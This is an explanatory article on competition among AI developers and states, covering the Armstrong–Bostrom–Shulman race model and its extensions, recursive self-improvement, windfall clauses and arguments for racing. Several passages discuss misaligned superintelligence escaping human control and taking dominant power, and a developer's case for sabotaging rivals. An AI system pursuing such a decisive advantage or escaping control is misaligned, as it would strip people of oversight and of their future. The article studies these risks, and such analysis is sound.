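# Race dynamics between AI developers and the argument that rivals are an existential threat

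## Background: who is competing and for what

In the study of AI, race dynamics are the ways competition to be first changes how much risk each competitor accepts. The competitors are companies and states that want to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon afterwards.

Every developer has to divide its effort between making a system more capable and making it safe. Much of the safety work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Alignment takes researchers, computing power and, above all, time, and a company has less time when it expects a rival to release a system next month. The worry is that each competitor will then accept risks it would refuse if it had no rivals. The most extreme of these risks is existential catastrophe,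 meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the potential value of humanity's future.

A second argument about the same contest is that a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe, which can make almost any way of preventing it look justified, including more haste, sabotage or force. People who accept the first argument usually want the race to slow down, while those who accept the second may want to win it by nearly any means.

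### The competitors in December 2026

The American field is small. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies that began as AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several technology giants that build their own models, chiefly Google but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In Gul's view, competition at the frontier (the most capable models at a given moment) is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their releases can be days apart. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

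These rivals also own stakes in each other. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Google agreed to buy $10 billion of its stock in a separate placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers train on, agreed to buy the same amount.

China has many more developers of roughly comparable strength. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi also maintain model families. Gul recounts that Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Advances at one company spread well beyond it because many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer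 publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

Estimates of how far Chinese companies trail American ones vary. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's composite index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It puts the lag at three to six months in September and possibly nine by the time it was published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site.

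The competition also involves the governments of the United States and China. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and its Commerce Department recently tightened the rules on renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. President Trump's slogan is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for advanced AI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the slogan and the recommendation as signs that Americans believe a race is under way. They add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and Gul describes Chinese developers as more interested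 in practical applications. The two countries may therefore not be competing for the same thing.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training runs this autumn. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI development, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, but neither company has stopped competing.

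### What they hope to win

AI developers are competing most immediately for money. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Investors are paying for the prospect of much higher revenue. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, forecasts revenue of $636 billion a year for the company in 2030, while William Blair, a bank which had no part in the sale, forecasts $414 billion, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist. OpenAI has told its own investors to expect $446 billion.

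Governments care about a different prize. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei treats advanced AI as a source of economic, military, scientific, intelligence and diplomatic power. Strategists worry most about the military power. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that a sufficiently capable system could make an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence without gaps. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may act on that belief, even if it is wrong.

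The largest prize people talk about is control over the future. Some writers think the first project to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The winner might then bring about lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule or values, becomes permanent.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their more capable successors, is the main reason a lead of a few months might matter so much. In its full form, the systems do this without human guidance. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how a developer hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping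 to build the next.

Suppose two AI companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. The leader's own models then become good enough to double its rate of progress. The follower needs three months to reach that point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six. The lead is still three months on the calendar, but the gap between the two companies' systems has doubled. A later doubling of the leader's rate would widen the gap further.

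It is less certain that the loop will keep accelerating, because two things hold it back. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and doubling the rate at which researchers find improvements takes four times the labour. Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

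The first stages of the loop may already exist. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. Outsiders have limited means of checking these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

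### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why competitors don't agree to be careful, even if haste is dangerous for everyone. In this game theory problem, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies it to AI: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

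Two developers, A and B, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. "Careful" means finishing the safety work before the next training run, and "fast" means skipping some of it. The numbers rank the outcomes for each developer, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

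In the table, if B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast in either case, and so does B. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

Both going fast is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. A promise from A to be careful doesn't change this, because B still does better by going fast.

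Suppose the numbers are amounts, and a regulator takes 2 points from any developer that goes fast. Going fast then yields 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, while being careful yields 3 and 1. With this penalty, being careful is the better choice in both cases. This is roughly why employees of the leading companies, in a petition that Axios describes, asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development rather than asking their own employers to stop alone.

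The dilemma also depends on the ranking in the table, which could be wrong. A disaster caused by A's system would harm A too. If both developers recognize this and would rather be careful together than win by rushing, the 3s and 4s in the table change places. The game then has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both are fast. A developer that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, so the obstacle to both being careful is mistrust. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Much of the argument about AI races is about which of the two games the developers are in.

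### Three races under one name

People use "the AI race" to mean several different contests. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists races to AGI, to recursive self-improvement, for talent, for the best models and for the best test scores. Most of these belong to one of three broader races.

AI companies compete for customers in a race that has no set end, and the lead can change. OpenAI's revenue last year was nearly three times Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic pulled ahead because of its coding tools, with forecast revenue of $53 billion against OpenAI's $35 billion, according to figures relayed by Minval Politika. The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI's coding tool has since gained ground. A company that falls behind in this race loses money and staff but can recover.

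States race for power relative to their rivals. That power comes from armies, economies and alliances, and the race lasts decades. Its typical problem is what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. A state could do well in this race by using ordinary AI throughout its economy and armed forces, without trying to build a superintelligence.

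The race between projects to reach superintelligence first is the only one of the three that is supposed to have a definite end. The competitors might be companies, governments or some combination. If the claims about decisive strategic advantage are right, coming second could be worth very little.

These races affect one another. Anthropic lists computing among the uses for the money from its share sale, and computing is what a project aiming at superintelligence needs most. Chip controls meant to hold back China's armed forces also hold back Moonshot AI. But an argument about one race doesn't automatically apply to another. An argument that the United States should not fall behind China in military power doesn't show that Anthropic should hurry to beat OpenAI. Sales and public rankings also don't show who is closest to superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's data covered three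 internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen.

### Two fears about a rival

One fear is that a rival will rush, fail at alignment, and lose control of the system it builds. The rival's intentions would then hardly matter, because the system would no longer serve its makers. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a superintelligence might come to stand above all other states, but that a superintelligence outside human control might take that place itself. Anyone who fears this has to count their own side's haste as a danger too.

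The other fear is that the rival will build a system that does exactly what it is told, and will use it to dominate others, perhaps permanently. Successful alignment makes this danger greater, since a system that reliably pursues what its developers intend will do so even when their intentions are bad.

The fears therefore call for different policies. Sharing safety research with a rival makes an accident less likely, but it may also give the rival a system it can safely use. Slowing down at home reduces the chance of an accident there, but it may let the rival finish first.

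Many people fear both building AI too fast and leaving it to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls it reckless to build the technology too fast, but warns that not building it could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

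These fears have led to four positions. The first is that competition makes every team less safe, whoever wins. The second is that a careful developer does the most good by staying ahead of rivals it trusts less. The third is that a rival's success would be as bad as extinction, which could justify drastic action to prevent it. The fourth, a reply to the third, is that treating rivals as existential threats is one of the most dangerous things a competitor can do.

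## The case that competition makes every team less safe

People can believe that competition makes every team less safe without thinking any developer is wicked or careless. On this view, the danger depends less on who wins than on how many teams are racing, how close together they are, and how much each would mind losing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave the argument a mathematical form that much later work builds on. Its model includes little about AI beyond a prize for finishing first and a danger that grows as teams skimp on precautions.

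### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The capabilities are independent random numbers, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

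Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to e = 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

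The size of μ determines how much ground a team can gain by skipping precautions. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution moves a team forward by the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At μ = 10, it moves the team forward by only a tenth of that gap, and skill mostly decides the race.

A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, because finishing sooner would gain it nothing.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

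Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation in AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which route will lead to it.

If both teams plan on total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595. It will cause a disaster in one out of ten of the races it wins, but its expected payoff still rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team has the same reason to cut its precautions, and once it does, the first has a reason to cut again.

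To find where the cutting stops, suppose all n teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost is the extra risk ε in the races the team would have won anyway. It would have won one in n, so the cost is ε/n. Cutting stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

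es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions.

For the two teams in the example, s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is also 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, but each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8. A team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins, which happens in one race in five instead of one in two. But the same small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by as much.

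Enmity matters as much as the number of teams in this formula because the two appear only as a product. When enmity (e) is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

### Why knowing more can make things worse

Suppose instead that every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's lead in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can beat it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team therefore undercuts the leader when

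s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without risking its lead. Going lower would only add to the danger, since it is already winning. If Δ/e is 1 or more, it takes full precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, its safety rises to 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and it is totally safe when enmity is 0.2. Two teams that know they are evenly matched take no precautions unless enmity is zero.

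In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Comparing gains and losses as before, separately for each value of x, gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team therefore chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

Setting μ = 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

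| | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing has to assume it has an average chance of winning, so cutting its precautions endangers a prize it may well win. A team that learns it is weak expects to lose anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting them. A team that learns it is strong does not take more care than it would in ignorance, because it knows that weak rivals are cutting their precautions. Even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher than the μ/(en) that every team would choose in ignorance.

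Learning rivals' capabilities as well as its own can make a team more or less safe. A leader drops most of its precautions if it finds a rival close behind but can keep them if it is far ahead. With two teams and e = 0.5, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in a quarter of races, so the risk is 0.42 rather than 0.56. But knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the risk when capability matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is about 8% when teams know only their own capability and about 23% when they know everyone's. This is because a dangerous race requires two weak teams when each knows only its own capability, but when they know everyone's it requires only two teams of similar strength, which is more common.

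Extra teams usually add danger, but they reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues don't take this as a general reason to break up large projects, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other. Today's leading developers release models days apart and outsiders score them on the same tests, so their situation is closer to the case in which every team's capability is known and extra teams always add danger. The comparison is inexact, though, because companies also keep unreleased models for their own use.

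The model shows that, if its assumptions hold, the danger grows with enmity and with the advantage a team gains by cutting corners, however well-meaning the teams are. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers.

### What enmity measures

The "enmity" parameter covers anything that makes losing worse for a team, not only hatred of its rival. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) suggest that enmity might be high because the teams are already rivals or because the stakes are large. They doubt that the United States would have accepted as much risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners when designing the next fighter jet, since the loser will be only slightly worse off.

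Enmity can therefore fall without anyone becoming friendlier, if the winner has to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a rule to the 2013 model. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a share t, the effect on safety is the same as multiplying enmity by

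(1 − t)/(1 − td),

where d is how bad, on the same scale from 0 to 1, the companies think it is for money to go to the chosen causes instead of to themselves. If they value the causes as highly as their own profits (d = 0), a promise to give away half the prize cuts enmity from 1 to 0.5. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 0.67 to 0.42 at μ = 1. If they regard the money as wasted (d = 1), the promise changes nothing.

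Bova and colleagues found that companies in the model often gain by making the promise, especially when the race is most dangerous. Outside the model, the promise is hard to enforce. A company that has just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to obstruct any court that tried to hold it to its word. And a government that fears for its security may care little about a share of the profits.

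Armstrong and colleagues suggest other ways to lower enmity, including building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. A merger also reduces the number of teams.

### If luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the team with the higher score only a better chance of winning. They call the strength of this advantage decisiveness, m. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 62% of the time at m = 5 and more than 99% of the time at m = 50. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

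In their results, decisive races are usually more dangerous. If a small gain in speed barely changes the odds of winning, a state has little reason to give up safety for it. Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer, because it becomes clearer which efforts will pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the Americans were spending heavily. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If the pattern holds for AI, the pressure to sacrifice safety will be greatest near the end of the race, when mistakes do the most harm. In that case, exaggerated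 confidence about how soon AI will arrive could also add to the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that when states are hostile, knowing each other's capabilities can be more dangerous than secrecy. This still holds when decisiveness is high, but openness is safer when it is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, in which the change comes at m = 6. Two states that can see they are level have the strongest reason to cut corners, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. A state that only suspects it is behind responds less to a change in the odds.

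Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with weapons history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans, but they could not see how many missiles he had, believed they were behind, and hurried to build their own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. When South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, its rivals did not know how far it had got, and no race followed. These cases show how the mechanism might work but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, and the missile race was more about the number of weapons than about precautions against accidents.

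In another version of their model, the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if the loser ran dangerous tests before the race ended. This makes the race more dangerous. If overall safety is the average of the two teams' levels, a team's carelessness lowers it by only half as much as when that team's level alone counts. In the earlier example of two ignorant teams at e = 1 and μ = 1, each team's safety then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The 2013 model is therefore too optimistic in assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but too pessimistic in assuming that the highest score always wins. It isn't clear which assumption matters more for AI.

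### How much of the haste comes from competition

A developer might hurry even without rivals, because it wants the benefits of AI sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate competition from other reasons for speed. Gan models the months between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. Besides impatience, labs have two reasons to race: each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each ignores the losses its own haste might inflict on them.

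In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The gap has two causes that strengthen each other, so the share due to the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. When Gan averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the lower-risk one.

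These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also adjusted how strongly the labs respond to the contest until they chose to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest had to account for any haste that the other motives could not explain. The calculation can't show that labs would race that hard, but it is good evidence that the contest would be the main reason if they did.

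Gan also finds that openness helps, which is compatible with the 2013 result because the two models define openness differently. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Gan has labs publish every discovery immediately, so that all of them work from the same knowledge. No lab can then get ahead by rushing, and the contest disappears. Real open releases come late and leave things out, so they would remove only part of the contest, and knowing that a rival is level with you may be dangerous if you can still overtake it.

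### If safety work doesn't simply slow a team down

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety means one less unit of speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common name for this tradeoff, the "alignment tax". The assumption is too simple, because some safety work helps a company compete. Customers don't want a system that ignores instructions, so a company that makes its system more obedient may gain on its rivals. The race model applies only to precautions that a company would skip if it cared only about speed, such as months of testing after a system already sells. If no such precautions existed, competition would do no harm in this model.

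The trade-off is milder in Gan's model. Safety research uses chips that could have gone to capability research, but half of the usual safety learning comes with time alone, without dedicated computing power. Slowing down is therefore more effective than giving safety more computing power while continuing at full speed. Forcing every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

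Safety research can even backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands well. If the powerful version becomes somewhat safer, a state that was holding back may decide it is worth the risk. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

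In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the two states start at different levels of knowledge. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states can hold back at this stage. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. A safety advance that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the whole race more dangerous. Further improvements would eventually lower the total risk, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions and could not become more reckless.

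The effect is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be taking the greatest risks, in which case any safety improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra haste. Researchers could also try to make a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it instead. Both suggestions are hard to follow, because a researcher would need to know how close a rival was to deploying. The draft assumes that the two states can observe each other's knowledge, and its main results describe the safest equilibrium available to them, so real states may do worse.

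### If the race has many steps

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety only once, but a company can change course during a race, as Anthropic and OpenAI did this autumn. Some of the conclusions change when teams can respond to each other and learn during the race.

In the 2013 model with open information, a large lead is always good for safety, because the leader can be careful and still win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can act at any time, so a laggard may gamble on a technology it barely understands before the leader has finished. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance, it waits, and catching up makes the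 race more dangerous. An outsider who wants a safer race therefore can't always favour a close contest or always favour a wide lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from human players, whose unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of steps. At each step, a player either pays a small cost to be safe or skips it and moves v times as fast as a safe player. Each step brings in a little income, and finishing first wins a large prize. A player that is unsafe throughout has probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained, and the probability is lower for one that is unsafe only part of the time. Monitors may also catch an unsafe player, which then earns nothing for that step.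 Simulated players copy the strategies that have earned the most, so they don't need to calculate an equilibrium.

If the prize is close and large, two safe players share it after the full number of steps. Two unsafe players share it v times sooner, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. As a group, the players earn more per step on average by all being safe if 1 > (1 − p)v, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v.

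For safe behaviour to spread, however, it must also do well enough against unsafe rivals. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and none against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. Across both matchups, the unsafe player gets three times as much, before counting speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

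If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that players act safely without any rules. Between 0.33 and 0.78, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, players would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, which they call the innovation zone, everyone is unsafe, and a regulator that forced them to be safe would lower their average earnings.

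This is a real objection to the idea that competition always calls for safety rules, but it applies better to ordinary products than to existential catastrophe. "Social welfare" in the model means the average earnings of the players, which leaves out people outside the race and future generations. When unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the innovation zone includes risks of up to one in three. A company might reasonably take a 30% chance of losing its investment in return for a faster product. It's much harder to defend a 30% chance of human extinction on the same grounds. Han and colleagues report that their results for short races hold when the players share a setback between them, but that still doesn't count harm to anyone else.

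If the prize is very far away, income along the way matters more and safe behaviour usually prevails. The dilemma can then reverse, with players being more cautious than is good for their earnings. In that case, Han and colleagues would sometimes relax monitoring and encourage more risk-taking. A regulator would therefore need some idea of how close the prize is, which is one of the things AI researchers most disagree about.

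In a short race, adding players enlarges the dilemma zone until the zone in which risk alone keeps players safe disappears, because a single unsafe player is enough to take the prize. Retaliation doesn't help much. One strategy in the model starts out safe and then copies what its opponent did on the previous step, but in a short race the opponent already has a decisive lead by the time the retaliator responds, and the retaliator gets none of the prize.

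Han's original model has every player competing with every other on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks. When every player has the same few neighbours, the results barely change. When a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes rarer in almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator could influence the whole field by focusing on a few participants. The frontier companies might be such participants, but the result depends on others copying them, and a rival government may not.

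When competitors make repeated choices, they can also slow down together for as long as each sees the other doing so, a possibility the 2013 model rules out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any moment, and finds some equilibria in which both pause and others in which both race.

### If losing seems worse than disaster

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could be higher than 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out. Stafford and colleagues deliberately keep enmity below 1 because they are interested in leaders who would rather see a rival dominate the world than see both countries destroyed.

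The 2013 model can be extended slightly past this limit. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the derivation of s = μ/(en) doesn't depend on e being 1 or less. At e = 2, two teams at μ = 1 choose safety of 1/4, and the chance of disaster is 75% instead of 50%. When everyone's capability is known, raising e, the teams' enmity, above 1 makes no further difference, because the second team can't reduce its safety below zero and the leader therefore keeps a safety level equal to its lead.

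Enmity of this kind is a practical concern. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. The race models can show how much safety such officials would give up to win, but competitors in these models can only choose how to build and deploy their own technology. They cannot sabotage or attack a rival, though a government that thought losing was worse than disaster would have reason to consider both.

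## The case for staying ahead of less trusted rivals

A developer can accept that competition makes AI more dangerous and still decide to compete. It may believe that somebody will build advanced AI regardless, and that it is more careful or better-intentioned than its rivals. It can slow down and finish its safety work without losing first place if it is ahead when the most dangerous systems are close. If it stays out, less careful people will decide whether to slow down for safety work.

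Whether entering helps depends on how much the newcomer's presence worsens everyone's behaviour. Suppose that without the careful developer, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The careful developer's own AI would carry only a 10% chance, but its entry makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 40%. If it wins with probability w, the overall chance of disaster is

0.1w + 0.4(1 − w),

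which is below 30% only if w is more than 1/3. If the race makes the careful developer hurry too, and its own risk rises to 20%, it has to win more than half the time. At 30%, its entry cannot reduce the danger however likely it is to win.

Distrust of rivals greatly lowers the chance of winning that a developer needs to justify entering the race. If the careful developer thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own (an enmity of 0.5), with the original numbers it should enter whenever its chance of winning is above 1 in 12. The numbers are invented, but the case for entering clearly depends on the developer's own judgement of its rivals.

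### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Most of the argument appears in an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up fund Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman proposed a nonprofit whose technology would belong to the world. He suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide what was good for the world when this wasn't obvious. OpenAI launched in December 2015.

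According to Mowshowitz's critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also argued in a January 2026 essay that others will go ahead regardless.

But even if nobody can stop AI, one more project can change how soon it arrives and how carefully people build it. The emails show OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, bidding against each other from the start. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counteroffers, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wanted to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He also told his colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A developer that follows this advice, which may be sound for a start-up, will think the race is closer than it is, and the 2013 model predicts the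 fewest precautions when the race is close. A bidding war for researchers also speeds up the work, though it doesn't in itself reduce safety.

Some readers of the archive conclude that the founders made things much worse, since DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI. Defenders of OpenAI's founding can reply that competition would have come anyway, because the main idea behind recent progress, that AI systems improve with more data and computing power, was cheap to discover and one company was unlikely to keep it to itself for long. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalls measuring this improvement when a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train.

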